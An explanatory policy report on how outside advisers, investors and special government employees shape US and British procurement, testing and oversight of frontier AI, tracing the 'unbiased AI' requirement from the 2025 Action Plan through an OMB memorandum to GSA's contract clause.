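# External advisers in government procurement and oversight of frontier AI

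## What governments buy and check, and who advises them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Governments are customers of these companies and want the models for office work, software, intelligence analysis and war. They also supervise the companies to some extent, and want to know, preferably before the public can use a model, whether it could help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a power grid. A government can deal with the same company in both roles at once. In May 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Anthropic had a recently renegotiated testing agreement with the US Commerce Department while the Pentagon was trying to remove its products.

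Few officials know frontier AI models as well as the people who build, finance or study them, so governments take advice from outside. An external adviser is someone who advises government on AI while holding a position or income outside government, or expecting to return to one soon. Investors, company staff, consultants, academics and independent evaluators all do this work. They can advise at five steps between a president's announcement and a model running on a government computer: policy, purchasing rules, contract award, terms of use, and testing and monitoring.

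### The five steps and the bodies behind them

Policy sets what the government wants from AI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The order, which the legal database CounselStack reprints in *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave the job to a few senior White House figures, including the president's science assistant and his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The special advisor was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. The public also submitted more than 10,000 comments, according to a White House count cited by the House Science Committee (2026) in its background paper for a hearing on the plan. Submitting a comment is a very different kind of influence from helping to draft the plan. At this step, an adviser can affect the choice of aims, such as how much speed to trade for caution and which dangers deserve attention.

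Two White House bodies matter most here. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directs, advises the president on science and coordinates technology policy across agencies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an advisory committee, so people from outside government sit on it and advise the president collectively.

A purchasing rule turns policy into conditions that agencies must put to suppliers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, writes most government-wide purchasing rules and sends agencies memoranda on how to buy and use technology. Presidents also ask it narrower questions about money. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave OMB's director 30 days to determine whether federal grant programmes had funds for AI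 tools that detect software flaws. An adviser to the officials drafting a purchasing rule can affect the wording of its requirements, which matters because a requirement that only two companies can meet may decide a competition before bidding opens.

Advisers can affect whom the government invites to bid, how officials compare the offers and which companies win. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, so that each agency doesn't have to negotiate its own. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys for the armed forces. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Because so few companies can make these systems, each has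 a lot to gain from being chosen and from keeping a rival out.

Terms of use determine what the buyer may do with a model and what its maker may forbid. Some are in the contract and others are in the department's own policies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and required a review every year. An adviser can affect both what the limits are and who sets them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over who sets the limits, when the company refused to relax its own on autonomous weapons.

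The last step is testing and monitoring. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology does much of this work. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a late September executive order in which Trump told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

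Under voluntary agreements, developers let the centre examine models before and after release. In its May 2026 announcement, CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations and said that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can better see what the model is capable of. An adviser can affect which dangers the tests cover and which results count as alarming. Outsiders also build some of the tests. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's chemical risks, under a partnership that FedScoop describes in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Testing can also inform procurement, since the centre has worked with GSA on ways to evaluate AI systems, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

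Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has a larger staff. It tests frontier models and likewise has no direct regulatory powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, which allows the Commission to fine them.

Decisions do not always pass through the five steps in order. During 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, the centre's staff seem to have tested the technology days beforehand but had little effect on the outcome. The article attributes the decisive influence to people the president listened to: Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. It relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting,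 so exactly who was involved is uncertain. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary body to coordinate all this, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), three other officials lead it with him: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

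The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027, but the White House can extend the work or hand it to an agency, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Hindustan Times in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

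According to the same account, the charter calls for a review of AI risks and of how the government now learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, followed by recommendations for strengthening the federal response under existing legal authority. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. The Force has divided the work among its leaders, according to remarks by Clayton in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael runs a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, handle the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge of September 2026 in which the heads of leading AI companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

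It is unclear how much authority the Force has. Its first meeting did not touch on new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Yet its leaders warned AI companies that same week that late notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would pursue wrongdoing. Michael has gone further and said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, which makes the arrangement voluntary only in a limited sense.

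Outsiders contribute to the Force in two ways. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are external participants. The Force has also commissioned a report from PCAST, a committee with outside members, on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends; and "model control and accountability". The report will be the Force's main piece of evidence on the risks of AI. Clayton said that Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs PCAST, would lead the study.

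### Why governments need outsiders, and why that is a problem

Pay is the simplest reason. Federal salary scales have ceilings, and an AI company can offer shares on top of a salary that already exceeds them. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to concern about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his equity. One case cannot show how many researchers the loss of equity deters, but a researcher might understandably prefer to advise from outside and keep the shares.

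Expertise is also scarce, whatever the salary. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer includes a loan in its figure of about $15 million for the year, and says the British institute has almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also says that many people credit the American centre with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what their developers intend. The centre's problem is therefore more the number of staff than their quality, and some of the best learned their trade at the companies whose models they now test.

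Money could ease both of those shortages, but it would do much less to get government the information it needs. Only the developer knows in detail how it trained a model, what its own tests found before release and what has gone wrong since. CAISSI can examine a model without safeguards because the developer chooses to provide one. Michael is to design a warning system under which companies would notify the government of breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). That system will likewise depend on companies noticing these incidents and reporting them. So company staff will advise government in some form, however large the civil service grows.

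The people who know most therefore tend to be people who gain or lose by the decision. An investor in AI companies profits when agencies buy quickly. An engineer has reason to favour a test that her employer's model passes, and an independent evaluator gets more work from a rule that requires independent evaluation. These interests do not make their advice wrong. The investor may be right that an agency is too slow, and an agency that refused to hear anyone with a stake would have to rely on vendors' sales material. But officials often cannot tell good advice from slanted advice, because doing so takes the knowledge they sought from outside advisers.

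A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to serve the public in a decision also has a private interest that could sway how they carry it out. Shares are the obvious example, but a salary, a hoped-for job or loyalty to old colleagues can do the same. Even a scrupulously honest adviser can have a conflict, because the term describes a person's position. Accountability means that whoever makes or shapes a decision has to explain it to someone who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. This is hard to apply to advice because the adviser only recommends and the official signs, so each can blame the other when a purchase goes wrong.

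Accountability can also be missing on the government's side. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in a commentary that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether AI companies keep their commitments, that no threshold defines a failure, and that the executive can keep a model off the market without publishing its reasons. Cato also claims that a company therefore cannot turn to the courts, which is too strong as a general statement, since Anthropic has sued the government over the Pentagon's treatment of it. The complaint about missing criteria still holds, and it matters here because advisers' opinions carry more weight when no written standard governs a decision.

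### Four groups of people

Newspapers tend to call anyone who counsels a president an adviser, but the rules depend on where a person stands.

Outside advisers keep a position or income elsewhere while they advise. Some have a legal status, such as a seat on an advisory committee or appointment as a special government employee (a temporary federal worker who may keep outside work). Others have no legal status, but officials consult them informally.

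Ordinary officials hold government posts as their main job and answer to a superior for their work. Clayton, Kratsios and Kupor are all officials. Kupor was until recently a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Careers like his raise the question of the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts deal with, but his previous job does not make him an outside adviser.

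Paid contractors are firms that the government hires to draft requirements, compare products or run systems. Their obligations come mainly from the contract and procurement law. The usual worry is that a firm's recommendations benefit its other business.

Former advisers are people who used to advise the government on AI, either from outside or as staff. One is Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and has become a prominent commentator on the administration he served. By his own account in *Biography*, he was Senior Policy Advisor for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. He was therefore an official, and never an outside adviser to the White House in the sense used above. He now works at think tanks, chiefly the Foundation for American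 Innovation, and advises several private groups, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He lists no current government post with which these outside interests could conflict.

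## How outside advisers are appointed and gain access

An investor, an engineer and an academic who all advise the same agency on AI may be there on quite different terms. Those terms settle who pays them, how long they can stay, whether they keep their other job and which ethics rules apply. These are the main routes in the United States:

| Route | Who appoints | Who pays for the government work | How long | Outside income |
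|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | An agency or the White House | The government, or nobody | No more than 130 expected days in any 365; renewable | Allowed, even from a private employer for days spent on government work |
| Advisory committee member | The president for PCAST; often an agency head for other committees | Usually nobody | A set term, or as long as the appointing authority wishes | Allowed |
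| US Tech Force engineer | Federal agencies, through the Office of Personnel Management | The government | About two years | No private pay for the government work |
| Fellow or secondee | The host agency or congressional office accepts a candidate | A university, foundation or other nonprofit, wholly or partly | Usually one or two years | The outside body may pay the whole salary |
| Executive commissioned as a reserve officer | The Army | The Army, for time on duty | Open-ended, a few weeks a year | Civilian job and pay continue |
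| Informal adviser | Nobody | Nobody | As long as officials take the calls | No limit |

Special government employees (SGEs) have more freedom than other federal agency staff. Congress created the category in 1962 so that agencies could recruit experts who would not give up their careers for a few months of public work. Under the U.S. Code, it covers people who perform temporary duties, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. They can work full time for a few months or spread the days through the year.

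The second Trump administration has made wide use of special government employees (SGEs). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched court documents, public records and news stories and found at least a dozen SGEs besides Elon Musk in influential positions, including at the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. This count is a minimum because there was no complete public list. The group regards the use of SGEs as a way around ethics requirements.

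Members of advisory committees keep their outside jobs. Some are special government employees (SGEs), chosen for their own expertise. Others are representatives, who speak openly for an industry or another interested group. The main conflict-of-interest law applies to SGEs but not to representatives, on the theory that everyone knows whose interests a representative is defending.

The US Tech Force, run by Kupor's Office of Personnel Management, brings engineers into agencies as full-time federal employees for a fixed term. By late November 2026 it had hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector in less than a year, according to a White House release that MeriTalk reported. That total does not show how many work on AI, or whether any have a say in what their agency buys.

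Universities and nonprofits can also lend people to the government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency may borrow someone for up to two years, extendable by two more, while the lender keeps paying some or all of the salary. Congress also accepts fellows funded by outside organizations, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973.

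AI fellowships became controversial in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, had placed in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics said that Open Philanthropy was drawing attention to its own concern, a possible catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and away from harms AI was already causing. They also pointed to its ties to leading AI companies, which might gain from strict licensing. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent and did not tell fellows what policies to support. The source of a fellow's salary is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the fellow changed a bill on the funder's behalf. Without fellows, a congressional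 office that cannot afford an AI specialist might get its technical advice from lobbyists.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Their unit, Detachment 201, consisted of Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian careers and were to serve about 120 hours a year, helping the Army adopt commercial technology. Because Palantir already sold software to the Army, the Army had to keep at least Sankar away from decisions about his employer.

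### How to count 130 days

A limit of 130 days lets someone work half-time for the government all year and still count as temporary, since a year of 52 five-day weeks has 260 working days. Federal holidays reduce the working year to about 250 days, so someone working exactly half-time would have about five days to spare.

An agency has to decide whether someone qualifies as a special government employee (SGE) before the work begins. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, tells agencies to estimate in good faith how many days the person will work over the next 365 days. The person can be an SGE only if the estimate is 130 days or fewer. Someone who unexpectedly works more than that remains an SGE for the rest of the period, but the agency should reconsider the status before renewing it.

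A day counts toward the limit if the government pays the SGE for it or if the SGE does more than trivial work, and part of a day counts as a whole one. An adviser who spends two and a half days on government business every week works half-time but uses three days a week, or 156 a year. To stay within the limit, she would have to alternate between weeks of two full days and weeks of three. A long call with officials on a Saturday uses another day, wherever she takes it.

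### David Sacks's days

Sacks planned to work at almost exactly this limit. In December 2024 he wrote on X that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington "guiding policy" and half in Silicon Valley. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted the post in a letter to OGE (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also cited press reports that the incoming administration had scaled back a role created for Sacks because he did not want to work full-time for the government or divest from Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The post is stronger evidence than the press reports because it is Sacks's own account of his plans.

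By September 2025 Warren suspected that he had used up his allowed days. She, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six colleagues wrote to ask him how many he had worked. Their letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), counts from 20 January. On that basis, he would have reached 130 days on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day, or on 25 July if he had worked only business days. The letter is dated 17 September, which the members counted as the administration's 167th business day. The accompanying press release, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), gives 166, but the correct count is 167 if weekends and federal holidays are excluded.

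Those dates show when a full-time adviser would have reached the limit, but Sacks was supposed to be working half time. Half of the 167 business days is about 84, which would have left him 46 days under the 130-day limit. To exceed the limit by then, he would have had to do government work on 78 percent of business days, unless he also worked weekends. Craft Ventures had told the San Francisco Standard that he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar, his informal title.

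People around Sacks told Smith (2025), in *David Sacks’ rules for success in Trump’s Washington*, that he tracked his days carefully and still had some left. One White House colleague said Sacks had "no intention of leaving". The members of Congress took that remark as a warning sign, but it could also mean that he was rationing his days to stay longer.

The exact number of days he had served was not public, though a record of them could have settled the matter. The members asked for a list of every day he had served, the name of whoever was keeping count, and an account of any government work he had done from California. The last request was useful because calls and emails from Silicon Valley can also use up days, and these are harder to count than days in Washington, which can be counted from a travel diary. The letter gave good reasons to check his count but did not show that he had broken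 the limit.

Sacks stayed until March 2026. *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies' repost of a Verge article, noted that this raised questions about how a job limited to 130 days could last more than a year. The cap applies to days worked, as Bose explained for Reuters, so the length of the appointment is little evidence that he exceeded it. There were just under 300 business days between the inauguration and his departure. If he had worked half time throughout those fourteen months, he would have worked nearly 150 days in total but no more than 130 in any 365-day period.

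### From the White House staff to PCAST

On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as an SGE had ended and that he would co-chair PCAST. The executive order that re-established the council in January 2025 had already provided for him to lead it with Kratsios, according to *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026). He gave up his position as special advisor but kept his role on the council, where he said he could make recommendations on technologies other than AI. He also said he would keep helping with the president's AI policy framework, which the White House had released the week before.

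Trump had appointed PCAST's first 13 members a day earlier, and the council can have up to 24, according to MLex's *Trump announces members of Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Several of the appointees listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science* (2026) have a lot of money in AI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and both companies make large AI models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell the chips that run such models. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz come from Oracle, which rents out computing power, and Michael Dell's company sells servers. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups.

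The members are volunteers, and almost none are university scientists, as Taylor (2026) observed in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The 2025 order, as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise". The list spans several industries, with founders from nuclear power, fusion and computing, and includes the quantum physicist John Martinis. It is much narrower if diversity means including people who neither run nor invest in technology companies. Scientific American (2026) reported that Kratsios defended the selection by saying the council brings together "America's brightest minds". His defense has some merit, since Huang and Su know better than most academics how quickly the country can expand its supply of chips. They are less clearly the right people to judge how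 tightly the government should control the models their customers build, and PCAST must now report to the Super Intelligence Force on "model control", among other subjects.

Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was the other investor closely involved in AI policy at the White House. He worked with Sacks on AI while others handled cryptocurrency. Industry liked having them there. A senior AI executive told Smith that the two got in touch more in a week than the Biden administration had in four years. After a New York Times investigation into Sacks's investments, which Sacks called a hit job, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he was "grateful" for Sacks, according to an AFP profile carried by SpaceDaily. On 6 June 2026 Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*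 (2026), which credited him with a part in the administration's work on a national framework for AI regulation. Within about three months, the White House lost both of its best-known venture capital advisers from its staff, though Sacks continued to advise it.

### Telephoning the president

In May 2026, about two months after Sacks left his staff job, Trump abandoned an executive order that would have made AI models undergo an extended government review. The most detailed account is the Wall Street Journal's, which appears in the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. White House staff had spent months negotiating the order and had consulted a range of industry executives. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, told others that Sacks had talked Trump out of it in a last-minute call. This surprised Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was worried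 about what AI-assisted cyberattacks could do to the banks. At their urging, Trump later signed a scaled-back order, which asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing.

The account of the call comes from unnamed people describing what Wiles had said. She had a reason to blame Sacks for a defeat, but she was also well placed to know what had happened. Public events fit the general picture. In September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he called a live event of the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and Huang took the call on stage and put him on speaker. Sacks could reach the president easily enough that he did not need an office in the White House.

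It is harder to say whether Sacks changed Trump's mind. Trump had favoured rapid AI development since the start of his term, so the call may have reminded him of what he already thought. Wiles and Bessent also got part of what they wanted soon afterwards. On this evidence, Sacks had a lot of influence for someone whose formal job was to co-chair an advisory council. He could stop a particular text at the last moment and help weaken its successor, but the evidence doesn't show that he decided the policy.

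The same account, again citing unnamed sources, describes a second case. During the summer Demis Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist, pitched White House officials on an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI and prevent harm. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk did not. They worried about who would choose its members and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each of the three spoke to Trump separately, and Trump did not agree to set up the body.

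Their objection is serious because large companies that finance their own regulator could write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. But Musk and Zuckerberg compete with the companies they expected to benefit, and Huang sells chips to the whole industry. Hassabis had an interest too, because Google was expected to benefit. Trump was choosing between two groups of executives with a stake in the outcome, and it is not clear that anyone without one had comparable access.

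Membership of PCAST does not explain who reached the president. Zuckerberg and Huang are members, but *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Trump had left Musk and Altman off the first list. Musk reached the president anyway, and White House officials regularly held calls with Altman. Donations don't explain access well either. Huang gave money for Trump's new ballroom, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million, and OpenAI was one of the companies that the objectors did not want to strengthen.

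Some officials complained to AI executives that they could not build a consensus while chief executives went straight to Trump. Yet according to the Hindustan Times, some aides had to learn about AI as they went along and asked people at the AI companies to explain how things worked.

The White House did not dispute the account of the call in the statement the Journal quoted. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the administration was committed to innovation, the safe deployment of advanced models and national security. Sacks has publicly argued for light regulation, saying that product-liability law and existing protections against fraud are largely sufficient for now, and that companies are responsible for keeping control of their products. Trump argues that China will win the AI race if the United States slows down. Vice President JD Vance suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse" because so many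 AI companies were asking for regulation.

Vance's suspicion is reasonable, because established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. Sacks's argument is weaker where an accident could be very large. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm, and a company may not have enough money to cover a failure of the banking system, the sort of event Bessent had in mind. People without any investments also disagree about this, so Sacks's position does not prove that his holdings shaped his advice. But he gave the advice in a private call, so nobody else can check which arguments he used.

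### Matt Clifford's commission in Britain

Britain gave a similar task to an investor more visibly. In July 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for how the country should develop and use AI. British ministers can appoint advisers without an open competition, typically for a short and specific task. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in young technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. Like Sacks, he advised on a sector in which he had business interests.

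Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations. One was to expand public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Others aimed to help the public sector find, try out and buy AI products more quickly, which would benefit start-ups of the kind Entrepreneur First backs. The government published a response to each recommendation at the same time. He then advised the prime minister on AI until the summer of 2025.

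Ministers were as free to choose Clifford as Trump was to choose Sacks, and Clifford's interests were no less relevant. But Clifford's main advice was published as a plan, so anyone can check whether a recommendation would help companies he had backed and what the government did about it. The advice he later gave the prime minister in person is about as hard to examine as what Sacks told Trump.

### The plan to use fewer special employees

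In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was planning to cut back its use of special government employees (SGEs). Stephen Miller, who had replaced Wiles as chief of staff on 6 November, had told associates he wanted to wind the designation down, according to unnamed people quoted in Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026). Several prominent SGEs had left in recent weeks or were about to. Miller's wife, Katie Miller, held the status while continuing to give public relations advice to large companies, including Apple, according to unnamed sources in an award entry published by the White House Correspondents' Association (2026).

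Fewer SGEs would mean fewer people who work for the government while a private employer pays them. Whether it would also reduce the influence of people with a stake in AI depends on where they go instead. Some might join the regular staff and give up their outside salaries. Others would probably go without a government post, and Miller is unlikely to stop them from advising the president. He has told associates that he does not intend to limit access to the president or filter the ideas that reach him, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside Stephen Miller’s frenetic first week as White House chief of staff*. An investor who calls the president as a private citizen does not have to count his days or comply with conflict-of-interest law, as he would if he were an SGE.

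## How advice becomes a purchasing rule or a contract

Since July 2025 the US government has required that the AI models it buys be free of what it regards as ideological bias. This requirement is easier to trace from idea to contract than most, because each stage produced a public text: a recommendation, an executive order, a memorandum to agencies and a contract clause. Readers can compare the texts to see what changed, but finding out who suggested the changes is much harder.

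### From the Action Plan to the OMB memorandum

The requirement began as one sentence in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The sentence recommended new procurement guidelines under which the government would contract only with frontier language model developers who keep their systems objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". It did not define bias or give officials a way to detect it.

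Ball says he was the primary staff drafter of the plan, which has more than 90 actions, but his account does not identify who proposed this one. FedScoop reported that Kratsios credited "overwhelming input from industry, academia and civil society". Many technology investors were already worried about biased chatbots. Fortune (2025) listed this worry among the preoccupations of the venture capitalists who had endorsed Trump. Sacks's *All-In* podcast helped host the event where the White House unveiled the plan.

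On the same day, 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that turned the recommendation into an instruction to agency heads and set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars them from slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

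The order excludes individual models, whereas the plan would have excluded developers. Under the plan, a company with one slanted model might have lost all its federal business. The order also applies to every large language model (LLM), frontier or not. If an agency ends a contract for non-compliance, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

Other provisions make the order milder than its title suggests. It required OMB to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive. OMB also had to let vendors satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), which turned much of a requirement about model outputs into a disclosure requirement.

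The order names no drafter. It required OMB to consult the head of federal procurement policy, the GSA administrator and Kratsios. But Sacks publicly credited Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist outside the government. He wrote on X that when people asked him how to define "woke", he had told them to call Rufo. Rufo replied that he had also helped to identify DEI ideas in the documents that guide how models behave. Their posts are rare direct evidence that an informal adviser contributed to a purchasing requirement, although they do not show which words in the order, if any, were Rufo's.

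OMB's guidance was due within 120 days and took 141. Russell Vought, its director, signed the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December. It gives agencies a minimum list of things to request from anyone selling an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
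- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, or details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. OMB discouraged agencies from demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine its behaviour.

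The memorandum also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. That gives an agency firmer grounds to end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply the memorandum's principles to them as far as practicable. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting officers to write the requirements into solicitations.

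Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objected that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. The first objection is largely right about the minimum list, since the developer writes most of the documents on it. OMB asked agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract, so an agency with a long contract could wait years. The memorandum names no outside adviser. OMB also restated the neutrality principle without its reference to DEI and did not explain why.

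### GSA's three versions of a contract clause

OMB mentioned in a footnote that GSA was developing sample contract terms on AI transparency. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on 6 March 2026, went far beyond transparency. It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system would not have been allowed to refuse a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model to comply.

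Neither the executive order nor the OMB memorandum contains such a licence. OMB had told agencies to collect the vendor's acceptable use policy, and GSA proposed to override that policy. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the draft came shortly after federal agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's products, in a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use them for "all lawful purposes". The timing suggests that the dispute influenced the draft. GSA's text cites other documents for its definitions of American AI and LLMs but gives no source for the licence.

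The last paragraph of the draft also let the agency and the contractor agree to revise the section containing the licence for an individual order. They could not use that paragraph to remove the neutrality terms or a ban on foreign AI.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and issued the clause on 28 September. The main differences emerge from the March text and from comparisons in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026):

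| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI capabilities in general | LLMs that process government data | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and government data goes in or comes out |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, subject to other law and mandatory clauses |
| Government data | Government owns inputs and outputs, including logs; no training on them | Similar ownership and training ban | Logs and metadata excluded; training only with express permission |
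| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award; evidence of compliance on request | Trade secrets exempt from documentation duties | Changes made for foreign governments; a summary of the steps the system records; evidence on request |
| Foreign and open-source components | Foreign components banned, with no exception for open source | Ban removed; duties pass down to developers and other suppliers | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models |
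| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles; DEI named as a dogma | Mandatory truthfulness and neutrality; ban on introducing bias through training or prompts | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Removal costs after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The issued clause dropped the neutrality principle as a direct obligation, so a requirement that was originally about ideological bias is now mostly about trying to be accurate. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and a contractor must provide testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles if asked.

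GSA also gained more power to suspend models. The June draft let it suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, but the issued clause lets it do so "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A vendor worried about political pressure might care more about this change than about the missing principles.

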